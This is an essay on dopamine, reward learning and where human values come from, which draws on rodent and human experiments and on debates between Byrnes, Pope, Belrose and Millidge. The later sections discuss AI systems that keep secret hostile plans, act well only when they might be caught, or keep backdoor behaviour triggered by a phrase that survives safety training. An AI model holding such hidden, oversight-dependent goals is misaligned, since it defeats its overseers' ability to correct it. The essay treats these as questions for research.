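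The model also needed both layers, because with only one it didn't develop one-sided strategies or go through the long early period of random choice seen in the mice. Such a period can arise in the two-connection chain because the update to each weight is proportional to the other weight. If both start near zero, neither changes much at first. A one-sided strategy then develops in stages.

1. A mouse that happens to favour the right gets most of its early rewards there.
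2. It learns that the right-hand pattern predicts water for choosing right.
3. It now expects too much when it chooses right, and the resulting negative errors weaken its general preference for the right.
4. It starts to choose left whenever the right-hand pattern is missing. This is usually correct, so little error remains to teach it about the left-hand pattern.

In the model, the dopamine signal is one number for a whole pathway. The recordings came from optical fibres that collected light from many dopamine release sites at once, so they couldn't show whether neighbouring neurons received different signals. The experiment therefore doesn't show that dopamine delivers a backpropagated error to each neuron, although the title's "deep network teaching signals" could suggest it.

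The need for two layers is relevant to Byrnes's view that TD learning is a crude tool. If reward also trains the first layer, it can change how the mice represent the patterns as well as how much they value them. But the evidence is indirect. The model's first layer learns by gradient descent, and the experiment didn't test how a brain would get around the weight transport problem. Liebana and colleagues also didn't measure dopamine in the frontal cortex, and they accept that other learning rules might explain some of their results.

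### Does dopamine signal reward errors at all?

In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine in two parts of the striatum while rats learned to predict neutral cues as well as rewards. In both parts, dopamine release followed errors about both the neutral cues and the rewards. If neurons can't distinguish between the two kinds of error, dopamine is a less reliable guide to value than the standard theory assumes. For example, a surprising noise just after the girl shared might strengthen her tendency to share, although nothing good had happened. The brain could avoid this if other signals showed which kind of error had occurred.

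Some neuroscientists doubt that dopamine signals an error. One alternative is that it sets the learning rate, while the error comes from somewhere else. Suppose one neuron has an error of +1 and its neighbour an error of −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, their synapses change by +0.1 and −0.1. If dopamine doubles the rate, they change by +0.2 and −0.2. Learning could then be very precise even if every neuron received the same dopamine signal, because dopamine would control only the size of the changes.

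The experiment by Liebana and colleagues counts against the simplest version of this theory, in which dopamine only speeds up learning. A wrong choice brings no water, so releasing dopamine after wrong choices should have taught the mice to avoid them faster. Instead, the mice made more of them. Dopamine might still set the learning rate elsewhere in the brain, or it might both reinforce choices and set the learning rate.

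Dopamine might instead mark an important event and prompt the brain to work out what caused it. Learning would then be only as specific as the brain's record of what came before the event. This could allow learning after delays as long as the one before the father's praise at supper, because a search through memory isn't limited to synapses active in the last second or two. But Yagishita's experiments show that dopamine can also strengthen a synapse in a slice of tissue, where no such search is possible.

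### Between one number and one per neuron

Dopamine probably belongs on the third rung of the ladder, where groups of neurons receive different numbers. The tail of the striatum and the ventral striatum received different kinds of error during the same task, which is the clearest evidence that dopamine is above the second rung. Dabney and colleagues also found that neurons in a single area can respond in opposite ways to the same drop of water.

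The main evidence that the dopamine signal is below the fourth rung is anatomical. There are too few dopamine neurons, and their axons overlap too much, for each striatal neuron to get its own number. None of these experiments found dopamine signals that differed between neighbouring striatal neurons according to whether each neuron had helped. The MIT team looked for that kind of difference in cortical dendrites.

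Signals for groups can still produce a lot of learning, as they did in the simulations by Yamada and colleagues. The left and right tails of the striatum have a similar arrangement if each receives errors about turns in one direction. So Belrose is right to call the reward system's updates "targeted" in the sense that they can single out a region and its recently active synapses. Dopamine alone doesn't appear to single out the synapses that caused the result, but it might if other feedback marks them in advance.

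By Bolam and Pissadaki's figures, people have about 32 times as many nigral dopamine neurons as rats, but more than 300 times the volume of striatum. The human brain could therefore send many more different signals than the rat brain, but each signal could be coarser because each neuron has to cover about ten times as much tissue.

Some findings in rodents have parallels in non-human primates. Greenstreet and colleagues point out that the dopamine neurons supplying the primate counterpart of the tail fire around eye movements towards the opposite side but don't respond to differences in reward. Habits stored in that region can last more than 100 days without reinforcement. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports a mixture of optimistic and pessimistic neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex of primates, though these are not dopamine neurons. Human dopamine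 signals therefore probably vary between regions too, but it is somewhat less certain that they vary between neighbouring neurons.

The exact time window is harder to apply to humans because it was measured in slices of young mouse brain. Extending the findings to social rewards is even harder, because the mice in these tasks worked for water, which arrived soon after a correct choice and was always valuable to a thirsty animal. The recordings don't show whether a parent's praise would send similar error signals throughout a child's striatum or only to parts of it.

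## How much of human value is learned from reward?

A thirsty mouse wants water without being taught to, but the origin of a person's wish to see sweets divided equally is less clear. Even a complete account of how dopamine changes synapses would explain that wish only if people acquire it through those changes. Writers who agree about much of the neuroscience disagree about whether they do.

### Drives, words and experience

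In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from the rewards that innate drives produce. On his account, the steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies these rewards, which train the cortex and the rest of the learning subsystem. He argues that if MuZero, a program that learns to play games, always received a reward of zero, it would produce random outputs forever and would never start fighting for justice. He also points to rodents, in which researchers have found small groups of hypothalamic cells that organize aggression, and others that organize parenting and social contact. His philosophical argument is that a cortex trained only to predict learns what is the case, and by Hume's law nothing about what ought to be follows from that alone.

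The strongest evidence here is the rodent cells, although they concern parenting and companionship rather than fairness. The MuZero comparison shows that a reward learner needs some reward, but that reward needn't be social. A child whose only innate rewards were food and comfort might still come to value fairness if fair children got more of both. Hume's law limits what a person can validly conclude, but it probably doesn't limit what can cause a person to act.

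In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes complains that Pope and Belrose conflate two explanations of how children acquire values. One is that evolved drives make children want to fit in and imitate role models, and the other is that parents and society gradually shape them with rewards and punishments. He leans towards the first and finds the second almost as absurd as crediting parents with their children's four-chambered hearts. He does allow that parents can do terrible damage, for example by starving or isolating a child.

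Beren Millidge, who co-wrote the paper on prospective configuration, thinks human values are mainly linguistic concepts. The girl hears people call things fair, selfish or kind, and her cortex learns these concepts by predicting what it will hear next, much as a language model does. The strongest innate rewards concern bodily needs, so they seldom guide her choices once she is fed and safe. She then relies on her idea of what someone like her should do, which she learned from her culture. Reward still matters, because it makes words such as "good" and "right" feel pleasant, and the feeling spreads to ideas that people mention alongside them. Millidge describes this account as highly speculative and almost certainly wrong in many respects.

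Shard theory puts more weight on each child's own history, in which simple rewards such as praise strengthen whatever thoughts led to them. The three positions overlap a good deal, since Byrnes also believes that people learn their goals within their lifetimes, and Millidge draws on both Byrnes and the shard theorists. The positions differ on whether the content of a person's values depends mainly on the drives she was born with, the language she grew up in, or the particular occasions on which she happened to be rewarded.

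### A repulsive lever becomes attractive

An experiment on rats shows that a motive can appear without a history of reward. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall of a box. When one lever appeared, a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water and a third by nothing. Touching a lever didn't change what the rat received. The rats soon nibbled the sugar lever whenever it appeared and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

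After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats, which had never been short of sodium, with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe sodium deficiency. The next day the rats saw the levers again, at first without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, they went to it and sniffed and nibbled it. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever didn't change, and they went on ignoring the third. They didn't taste the salt water again until later that day, and this time their tongue movements were mostly those of rats enjoying a taste. Five days later, with their sodium back to normal, they were much less attracted to the salt lever.

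Standard TD learning can't produce this. It keeps one stored, or cached, value for each cue and changes it only after an error. Suppose each squirt of salt water is worth −1 and each error changes the value by a tenth. After 50 pairings, the salt lever has a value of −0.99. The injections change the rat's body but not that value, so the rat should still avoid the lever. Even if every squirt were now worth +1, the value would take seven tastes to rise above zero, but the real rats changed their behavior without any new tastes.

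Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, argue that the rats must have stored what the lever predicted as well as how good or bad it was. This kind of learning is called model-based, because the animal has a model of what leads to what. A rat that knows "this lever means intense saltiness" can recalculate the lever's value when its needs change. It can do this without changing how it values the sugar lever, as these rats did.

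This doesn't quite solve the problem, because a planner usually gets the value of an outcome from memory, and all these rats' memories of intense saltiness were nasty. Predicting salt therefore wasn't enough for them to know that they would now like it. Some circuit had to evaluate the expected taste according to the body's current state. Dayan and Berridge discuss one possibility, dating back to Pavlov, that the lever might activate some of the same sensory areas as the taste itself, so that innate circuits react to it partly as they would to salt. Byrnes similarly interprets the experiment as the steering subsystem reacting to what the cortex expects.

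Dopamine neurons respond more strongly to salt when the body lacks sodium. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when rats with normal sodium levels tasted salty water, dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area fired less than usual. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks in activity than sugar had earlier. Robinson and Berridge found a related effect before any tasting. In separate rats, a marker of neural activity in this area rose more than fourfold when they were both sodium-deficient and presented with the salt lever.

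Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, offer an explanation that needs no planning. In their model the brain caches several values for each cue, one for each important kind of reward, and weights them by current need:

value of a cue = (need for salt × salt expected) + (need for sugar × sugar expected)

Each expectation comes from ordinary TD learning with its own prediction error. Suppose each lever predicts one unit of its own liquid and none of the other.

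| State of the rat | Weight on salt | Weight on sugar | Value of salt lever | Value of sugar lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Short of sodium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The expectations are the same in each row, and only the weight on salt changes. So cached values can explain the rats' behaviour after all, if the brain stores more than one per cue. Millidge and colleagues think this mechanism suits such a basic need, since fruit flies, which have no cortex, also adjust their behaviour to bodily needs. They found some support in recordings from 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey, which they acknowledge is a very small sample. Some of the neurons responded more to signs of banana and others more to signs of juice.

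On either explanation, evolution supplied the information that salt is good for an animal short of sodium, which reward had never taught these rats. This favours Byrnes's view that innate circuits keep judging what the rest of the brain expects. A shard built up by past reward can't explain the motive, because approaching the salt lever had never brought any of the rats a reward. People may have similar drives for company. If so, a girl who has just moved to a new town might suddenly want to play with a cousin she had always avoided and never had fun with.

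However, the effect does not extend to all behaviour. Robinson and Berridge contrast it with earlier experiments in which newly sodium-deficient rats failed to perform actions that would have brought them salt until they had tasted salt in that state. The difference may be that a lever sliding out of the wall is a distinct cue that can become attractive in itself, whereas a decision about what to do relies more on remembered outcomes. Dayan and Berridge add that after long training, animals sometimes keep working for a food that has become worthless to them. Human values probably also mix fresh judgements with stored ones, and the body has no obvious way to track a value such as fairness as it tracks sodium.

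### What words can change

People can also revise an emotional reaction because of something they are told. In *Model‐Free and Model‐Based Learning in Human Fear Conditioning*, volunteers learned that a certain cue came before a strong, unpleasant stimulus. Later, when the experimenters announced that the stimulus would return or reattached the electrode that delivered it, the volunteers immediately startled and sweated more at the cue, before they had felt the stimulus again. A learner with only cached values would have had to feel the stimulus again before its reaction to the cue changed.

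Brain scans fit this. *Evidence for Model-based Computations in the Human Amygdala during Pavlovian Conditioning* used a task in which a pleasant and an unpleasant cue sometimes swapped roles. Someone who understands the task can infer from a change in one cue that the other has changed too. A model of a learner who makes this inference matched activity in at least part of the amygdala, a region important for fear and other emotions, better than a model of one who relies on cached values.

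These findings make it plausible that ideas learned through language can quickly reach the circuits that make people want and fear things, as Millidge's account requires. But the volunteers already disliked the stimulus, and the announcement only changed what they expected. Learning that justice matters would have to make people care about something they didn't already care about.

Millidge proposes that the extra step is feelings spreading between related concepts. Suppose reward has given the girl's idea of kindness a value of 1 and her idea of greed a value of −1. The value of any other idea is its overlap with kindness minus its overlap with greed. When she is four, splitting sweets evenly overlaps 0.3 with kindness and 0.1 with greed, so it has a value of 0.2. Her wish to keep the sweets has a strength of 0.6, so she keeps them. Over the next four years she hears many stories in which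 kind characters share. By the time she is eight, the overlap with kindness has grown to 0.9 and the overlap with greed has fallen to 0, so splitting the sweets has a value of 0.9 and she splits them.

In this example, nobody praised her for sharing. The link between kindness and reward stayed at 1, and only her understanding of sharing changed. It changed through the same learning that lets her predict the next sentence of a story. This mechanism would also let propaganda work by repetition. It would explain why people's opinions on logically unrelated political questions tend to be correlated, since they hear those opinions together.

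Byrnes would object that predicting an action doesn't produce it. A language model trained to predict text produces human-like text automatically, because its prediction of the next word can become its output. The girl's brain predicts the sound of a voice or the sight of a moving hand, but these predictions aren't commands to her muscles. He concludes that people imitate because some history of reinforcement has made them want to. Millidge can accept much of this, since his account also uses reward to connect concepts with action. They would still disagree about where the content of values comes from. If children have an innate drive to resemble the people they admire, that drive explains why the girl copies her cousin, but whether she learns to share or to cheat depends on what her cousin does.

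Developmental psychologists have found that young children often copy every step an adult takes to open a box, including steps that do nothing towards opening it. By about three, many protest when a puppet breaks a rule of a game they have just learned, although the rule doesn't affect them and nobody rewards them for protesting. Their protests resemble the girl's objection to her teacher. Direct reward for each norm doesn't easily explain this behaviour, but a general reward for fitting in would explain it about as well as Millidge's account does.

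### What twin studies can tell us

Twin studies seem to offer a way to measure how much of a person's character is learned. They compare identical twins, who share virtually all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the DNA that varies between people. Suppose scores on a fairness questionnaire have a correlation of 0.5 between identical twins and 0.3 between fraternal twins. The simplest method doubles the difference, which gives a heritability of 0.4. The shared family environment accounts for the remaining 0.1 of the identical twins' correlation, and unshared experiences and measurement error account for the other 0.5 of the variation.

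Heritability in this sense is the share of a trait's variation in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Gamma and Liebrenz write in *Rethinking heritability* that it differs markedly from a more common biological notion with the same name. This kind of heritability concerns why people differ, so a trait can be entirely learned and still have a high heritability.

In the shard theory example, each of twenty occasions of praise added 0.05 to a link that favoured sharing, which competed with a wish of strength 0.6 to keep the sweets. Suppose that genes make one girl half as responsive to praise as the child in that example, and another one and a half times as responsive. After twenty occasions of praise, the first girl's link is 0.5, so she keeps the sweets, while the second girl's is 1.5, so she shares them. Both links would be zero without praise. Yet in a population of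 girls like these, all raised in the same way, genes would account for all the variation in sharing.

Genes can also influence behaviour through the body and other people's reactions. In a comment on *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, a reader imagines someone with a genetic tendency to be small and weak. Big, aggressive people are more dangerous to such a person, who therefore learns to fear them more. The heritability of behavioural traits also tends to rise as people grow up, which makes sense if older children choose more of their own friends and activities, and learn from what they choose. The rise would be odd if learning gradually erased the influence of genes.

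In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes endorses the theory that genes go a long way towards predicting people's personalities, and that parenting within the normal range makes little difference. He also holds that people acquire their goals and preferences during their lives by reinforcement learning, starting from a randomly initialized value function. These claims are compatible, as the example of the two girls shows, because genes could set the rewards from which people learn.

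But heritability can't confirm his comparison with the heart. Nearly everyone has a four-chambered heart, so a twin study of the number of chambers would find nothing, because there is hardly any variation for genes or upbringing to explain. The same would be true of an innate dislike of unfairness if everyone had it to the same degree. Twin studies are informative about drives that vary between people, so they are of limited use in the argument about human values, which is mostly about drives that people share.

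These studies are more useful as evidence against the idea that parents shape their children. If families varied greatly in how they taught fairness, and the teaching had lasting effects, children who grew up together should resemble each other more than their genes predict. For many personality traits, they do so only slightly. But almost all parents praise sharing, and an influence that every family exerts can't make families differ. The studies also can't measure the effect of what neighbouring families have in common, such as a language, a school and stories. Millidge thinks most of the content of human values comes from these shared sources, so low estimates for the family environment do little to refute him.

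### Damage in infancy

Evidence also comes from brain injuries, which sometimes leave people knowing a norm but not caring about it. Adults with damage to the lower and middle parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, often become irresponsible or inconsiderate, though they can usually still explain how people ought to behave. Neurologists have also described a few people with similar damage from infancy. Some grew up persistently antisocial despite a stable home, and they also had a poor grasp of social and moral rules.

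The contrast suggests that children need a working prefrontal cortex to acquire moral knowledge, but adults who already have that knowledge can retain it without one. The children's injuries were in the cortex, so the innate drives of the steering subsystem may have been largely intact, and their parents could praise and scold them. Those drives and ordinary parenting were apparently not enough for the children to acquire moral knowledge.

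An inability to learn from reward is only one possible explanation for the children's behavior. The prefrontal cortex also helps people plan, imagine consequences and control their impulses, and it has close links with both dopamine neurons and the rest of the cortex. A child who can't foresee her brother's disappointment will have trouble learning to mind it under any of the three accounts. There are also few cases, and no two injuries are the same. The cases support the view that moral motives have to develop, but they don't show which kind of learning develops them.

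### Dividing the sweets

In every account of what happened in the girl's brain between the ages of four and eight, her cortex first had to learn what disappointment looks like and what people mean by a fair share. The accounts differ on what happened next.

| Account | Synapses that matter most | Signal that changes them | What might have left her unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Those linking thoughts of her brother to circuits that judge how good a plan is | Dopamine, driven by innate reactions to other people's feelings and approval | Weak or missing social drives |
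| Millidge | Those in the cortex that relate sharing to kindness, plus a few that link kindness to reward | Mostly prediction errors, with some dopamine | A culture that admires taking the larger share |
| Shard theory | Those behind whatever she was thinking when praise came | Dopamine, acting on recently active synapses | Praise that came only when she was thinking of her mother |

One might use the last column to design experiments that tell the accounts apart, though nobody could run them on children. If Byrnes is right, a girl with normal social drives should become reasonably fair under many patterns of praise. If Millidge is right, her sense of fairness should follow the stories she hears, even when her parents reward something else. Shard theory predicts large differences between children who received the same amount of praise but attended to different things.

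A single value probably comes from several of these processes. The salt experiment is strong evidence that innate circuits can create a motive without relearning, and the fear experiments show that knowledge can change an emotional reaction at once. Children's protests over the rules of a game are hard to explain unless children can acquire whole norms at once. Praise could still slowly strengthen a motive that began as a drive or a copied habit.

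Most of the evidence for learning that resembles backpropagation concerns prediction and perception, the part the accounts agree about. Even the MIT mice may have learned from what they saw as well as from reward. Backpropagation in the reward system would also face the weight transport problem. In one version of the model by Millidge and colleagues, exact backpropagation in the striatum would require the connections from dopamine neurons to striatal neurons to match the connections running the other way. They considered this too strong an assumption and used fixed random connections instead, as in feedback alignment. The network still learned, although the two sets of connections came to match only partly.

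So if something like backpropagation helped to make the girl fair, it most likely taught her what fairness is and how her brother feels, while a coarser signal made her care. But the precise learning may help guide the coarse signal. In *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar, 2022), people made decisions in two stages and then rated an irrelevant feature they had seen along the way. Rewards changed the ratings, but the changes depended on whether, in hindsight, the person should have made that choice. If the same thing happens when the girl's father praises her at supper, her understanding of the afternoon could direct a single burst of dopamine to the thought of her brother rather than to the red cup.

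## Does reward remove old motives?

By age eight the girl shares her sweets, but she may still want the whole bag. Years of praise might have removed that wish or only outweighed it. Pope and Belrose expect training to remove an AI's hostile plans. In a passage that Byrnes quotes in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, they argue that gradient descent would detect a secret murder plot and make it less likely, because the circuitry behind the plot could be "dismantled and reconfigured into circuits that directly improve performance".

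Byrnes replies that a person can have a secret desire for years without acting on it, and that millions of thoughts in the meantime needn't overwrite it. He concludes that the argument fails for brains, and guesses that this is because TD learning is crude. Belrose answers that she sees no reason to expect the reward system to overwrite every secret desire, and asks how anyone knows that it doesn't.

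It is reasonable to ask whether reward removes old motives, because people can report only the desires they still have. If reward removed nine out of ten secret desires, people would still know about the tenth and might have forgotten the rest. But if there is no reason to expect reward to remove such desires from people, the claim that gradient descent would remove them from an AI has to rest on how gradient descent works, not on the human case.

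### An exact gradient and a hidden wish

In AI, a policy gradient rule updates each weight by multiplying the difference between the actual and expected reward by the weight's effect on the log probability of the action. A weight that had no effect on that probability doesn't change, even if the calculation is exact.

Suppose the girl's tendency to share is

tendency = a − g × s

Her learned push towards sharing is a = 1, and her secret wish to keep the whole bag has strength s = 2. The gate g is 0 when somebody might find out and 1 when she is certain nobody will. An S-shaped (logistic) curve turns a tendency of 1 into a 73% chance of sharing, and a tendency of −1 into a 27% chance. The learning rate is 0.1, and each outcome is 1 better or 1 worse than expected.

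| Situation | What happens | Change in a | Change in s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody might find out (g = 0) | She shares and earns praise | +0.027 | 0 |
| She has a little privacy (g = 0.1) | She shares and earns praise | +0.031 | −0.003 |
| She is certain of secrecy (g = 1) | She keeps the bag and her mother catches her | +0.027 | −0.027 |
| She is certain of secrecy (g = 1) | She keeps the bag and enjoys it | −0.027 | +0.027 |

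If she is never certain of secrecy and the gate stays at exactly 0, the wish will still have a strength of 2 after a million shared bags. Exact backpropagation would not change it, and a crude rule might not either. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes gives a harmless example. He wants to visit Paris but never has, and the desire may one day affect what he does even though it has not affected anything he has done so far.

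If the girl has a little privacy, she still shares, but the praise weakens her wish because the wish had made sharing slightly less likely. So reward can change a desire even if the person never acts on it. Many secret desires probably affect behaviour a little, through what people look at or whom they avoid. But reward can also strengthen a wish, as it does when the wish leads to pleasure that no one detects.

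### Pressure that doesn't go through the wish's own actions

Pope and Belrose's remark about reconfigured circuitry suggests that a motive can also be lost when training reuses its neurons for other work. The two-connection chain can show when this happens. Let w1 be 0.5 and w2 be 0, so the middle neuron is active but has no effect on the output. The output is 0, the target is 2, and the loss changes with the output at a rate of −2. The gradient for w2 is −2 × 0.5 = −1, so w2 rises to 0.1. On the next step w1 changes too, because the middle neuron now affects the output. Gradient descent has started to use the neuron for the new task, which may disrupt whatever the neuron did before.

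Neither weight would have changed if the middle neuron had been silent or if the output had already been right. Gradient descent can therefore dismantle a plot whose neurons are active while the network is still making errors, but it puts no pressure on a plot whose neurons stay silent until a signal that never occurs in training.

Engineers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. At 0.1% per step, the girl's wish would fall from 2 to 0.74 after 1,000 steps and to about 0.01 after 5,000, unless something kept restoring it. But decay removes anything unused, good or bad, so the wish to visit Paris would fade too. Byrnes also doubts that such penalties would favour the motives a programmer intends. He sees no reason to think "don't be misleading" is simpler to learn than "don't get caught being misleading". He expects a learner to acquire the second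 first, because it is more directly connected to other people's annoyance.

Reward can also respond to thoughts. Byrnes believes human compassion works this way, so that imagining someone's suffering feels bad even when nobody else will ever know. If the girl feels a pang whenever she imagines keeping the bag, the pang can weaken her wish even if she never touches the sweets. The AI counterpart would be a training objective that scored a system's reasoning as well as its actions.

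Crude TD learning is a poor explanation for lasting secret desires if it also applies to thoughts. Suppose the brain treats a daydream about Paris as a situation with a value of 1. Nothing good follows the daydream, so each one produces a negative error and lowers the current value by 10%. After 20 daydreams, the value is 0.12. The desire to go to Paris would soon fade in this simple TD learner, whereas an exact policy gradient computed only on actions would leave it intact. Something besides the crudeness of the learning must therefore help protect the desire in people.

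The daydreams might be pleasant in themselves, or the brain might not update on them. The second explanation is closer to Byrnes's later account, which discusses a fear of spiders in which just the idea of a spider causes strong arousal. No other brain signal indicates that a harmless garden spider doesn't warrant this reaction, so the prediction of arousal causes the arousal that confirms it. If the prediction is 1 and the resulting arousal is 1, the error is 0, and so is the exact gradient. Byrnes thinks such a fear can persist through thousands of repetitions.

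People can also avoid experiences that would change what they want. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to acquire a desire for cigarettes. People can protect a desire they already have in the same way, and this works against any learning rule that needs experience.

### Extinguished behaviour comes back

When experimenters teach an animal to expect a reward and then stop giving it, the learned behaviour dies away, which psychologists call extinction. *Sound check, stage design and screen plot*, a guide to designing fear experiments, lists three ways an extinguished fear returns: with time, in a different place, and after the animal again experiences the shock or other unpleasant event that first caused it.

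In *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011) tested the effect of place on 32 hungry rats. They used two kinds of box, one with striped walls that smelled of pine cleaner and a plain one that smelled of lemon.

1. For five days, each rat spent half an hour a day in one box (call it A), where pressing a lever brought food pellets at unpredictable intervals averaging about 30 seconds.
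2. For the next four days, the lever brought nothing. Half of the rats went through this in box A and the other half in the other box, B.
3. On the last day, each rat spent ten minutes with the lever in each box. Neither lever brought food.

Rats that had stopped pressing the lever in box B pressed more than ten times as much when they returned to box A. Rats that had both learned to press and stopped pressing in box A pressed 67.2% more in box B, where the lever had never brought food. All 16 rats in each group pressed more outside the box where they had stopped. In a second experiment, Bouton and colleagues gave some rats 12 sessions of extinction instead of 4. These rats pressed less overall, but the effect of changing boxes was no weaker.

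The second group's result is more informative because those rats weren't returning to a place they associated with food from the lever. Leaving the place where they had stopped pressing it was enough to make them start again. But this result is also less reliable, because three earlier research teams had failed to find it, and in *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, 12 rats that had learned to expect a reward after a cue responded less in the new place.

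The effect of returning to the original place is much better established, and it occurs in people. In *Correlations between psychological tests and physiological responses during fear conditioning and renewal*, volunteers' bodily fear responses to a cue rose sharply when they encountered it again where they had learned to fear it. *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* reports that rats trained to press the middle lever of a row briefly returned to much the same pattern of presses across the levers, so rats can recover more than a general eagerness to press.

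### Gradient descent predicts some of this

Exact gradient descent can also fail to remove what a very small network has learned, so a similar failure in the brain doesn't show that the brain lacks the precision to do it. Suppose a rat's expectation of food is the sum of one weight for the lever and one for the box. Both weights start at 0, and each error changes them equally. This is the Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard theory of conditioning, and here it is the same as gradient descent on the squared error.

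| | Lever | Box A | Box B | Expectation in A | Expectation in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training in A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After extinction in B | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |

In box B the network has learned perfectly that no food is coming, but the lever keeps half of its weight and box A keeps all of its own. A negative weight for box B cancels the lever's remaining weight. The expectation of food is 0.75 back in box A and would be 0.25 in a third box. Bouton and colleagues did find that pressing recovered in a third box.

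The simple model doesn't explain the results for rats that learned and stopped in the same box, because extinction would return the weights of both the lever and the box to 0. It can explain them if the box's weight changes faster than the lever's during extinction, perhaps because a rat pays more attention to its surroundings when expected food doesn't come. If the box's weight changes three times as fast, the lever ends at 0.25 and box A at −0.25, so some expectation of food returns in any other box. That would still be gradient descent, but with unequal learning rates.

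*SSCC TD*, which describes a TD model of conditioning, accepts that adding up separate weights contributes to these effects but reports plenty of evidence that it can't account for all of them. The model adds units that represent combinations of a cue and a place. In another experiment, Bouton and colleagues put rats in box A without the lever or food, to weaken the link between the box and food, but pressing still recovered there. A network with units for "lever in box A" could explain this, and gradient descent could train those units.

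Recovery over time requires a further assumption. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* proposes that the negative weight decays. If box B's weight decays from −0.25 to −0.125 over a month, the expectation there rises from 0 to 0.125. The expectation doesn't rise in a third box, because that box has no negative weight to decay. The paper therefore predicts less recovery over time outside the place of extinction, and its authors knew of no experiment that had tested this.

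A reminder can also bring behaviour back. In *Dopamine and Calcium Dynamics in the Nucleus Accumbens Core during Food Seeking*, rats learned that pressing a lever brought food and a light, then went through six extinction sessions in which it brought neither. The next test began with one flash of the light, and the rats pressed more than they had on the last day of extinction. However, pressing also turned on the light during the test, so the first flash may not explain the whole increase.

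In all these food experiments the animals presumably still wanted food. They retained their knowledge of how to get it, which is a skill or an expectation more than a motive. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes something closer to a change of motive. After long practice, a rat may keep pressing a lever out of habit for food that has become worthless to it. But a change of place or an unexpected reward can make the pressing depend on the food's value again, as it did at first. Reward had trained the habit without erasing the earlier, purposeful control.

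If the girl now shares out of habit, moving to a new school might revive both her old reasons for sharing and her old wish to keep the sweets.

### Wanting without liking

Addiction is the best-known case of a motive that persists after the reasons for it are gone. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) distinguishes liking a drug from wanting it. According to the theory, repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems more reactive to drug cues, and this change lasts long after they stop using the drug. They come to want the drug more even if they like it the same or less, and urges can return months or years after they quit.

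Some of the evidence for separating wanting from liking comes from rats. When researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in parts of the striatum, the rats stopped seeking food but still licked their lips at a sweet taste. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless, yet pressed the cocaine button more.

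This kind of wanting can persist even when learning about reward is perfectly accurate. Suppose the pull of a drug cue is its learned value times the sensitivity of the dopamine system, and both start at 1. Years later the drug brings little pleasure, and learning has correctly lowered the value to 0.3, but the sensitivity has risen to 4. The pull has therefore increased from 1 to 1.2. More accurate credit assignment for the value wouldn't help, because the errors that train the value don't train the sensitivity.

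Abstinence can also preserve an old motive, because a person who avoids drugs and drug cues has few experiences that could correct the value of those cues. Craving can be stronger after a month without the drug than in the first few days, which suggests that a lack of learning isn't the only cause. Craving also depends on place. Smokers who work as flight attendants typically don't crave a cigarette until near the end of a long flight.

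Other theorists explain addiction mainly by withdrawal, habit or weakened self-control, and some think sensitization matters only in the early stages of addiction. Drugs also act on the dopamine system directly, which praise does not, and by Robinson and Berridge's figures only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted. So addiction shows that a motive can outlive the pleasure that helped create it, but it may be a poor guide to how long an ordinary wish lasts.

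### Changing a memory after recalling it

Some neuroscientists think that recalling a memory makes it briefly unstable, so that the brain has to store it again. Extinction during that period might alter the original memory instead of hiding it. In *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories*, mice learned to fear a sound. A month later, some spent five minutes in an unfamiliar arena, and two hours after that they received a reminder followed by extinction. Their fear showed no sign of returning with time, in another place, or after a further shock. The groups were small, with nine or ten mice in each for the test of whether fear returned with time.

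The method doesn't work reliably in people. *Investigating the efficacy of the reminder-extinction procedure to disrupt contextual threat memories* used virtual reality to teach 40 volunteers to fear a place. Only some had a reminder before extinction, but both groups startled about equally the next day. The study differed from the mouse experiment, which used older memories and an unfamiliar arena. But results from other human studies also conflict, and some close repetitions of earlier successes failed to find the effect.

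Treatments can also weaken a motive without removing its dependence on place. In *The effects of compound stimulus extinction and inhibition of noradrenaline reuptake*, rats given the drug atomoxetine during extinction sought alcohol less a week later, wherever the researchers tested them, but they still sought it more in the place where they had learned to get it.

### Artificial networks keep old behaviour too

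Lasting traces of old behaviour are common in networks trained by backpropagation, so they are not a sign of a crude learning rule. Developers often fine-tune a language model to refuse dangerous requests, and a little further training can make it comply again. Models trained to forget a body of facts have recovered much of it after brief retraining. Researchers have also trained models to misbehave when a particular phrase appears, and found that later safety training without the phrase could leave the misbehaviour in place. When the phrase is absent, the misbehaviour is inactive, so the training has little effect on it.

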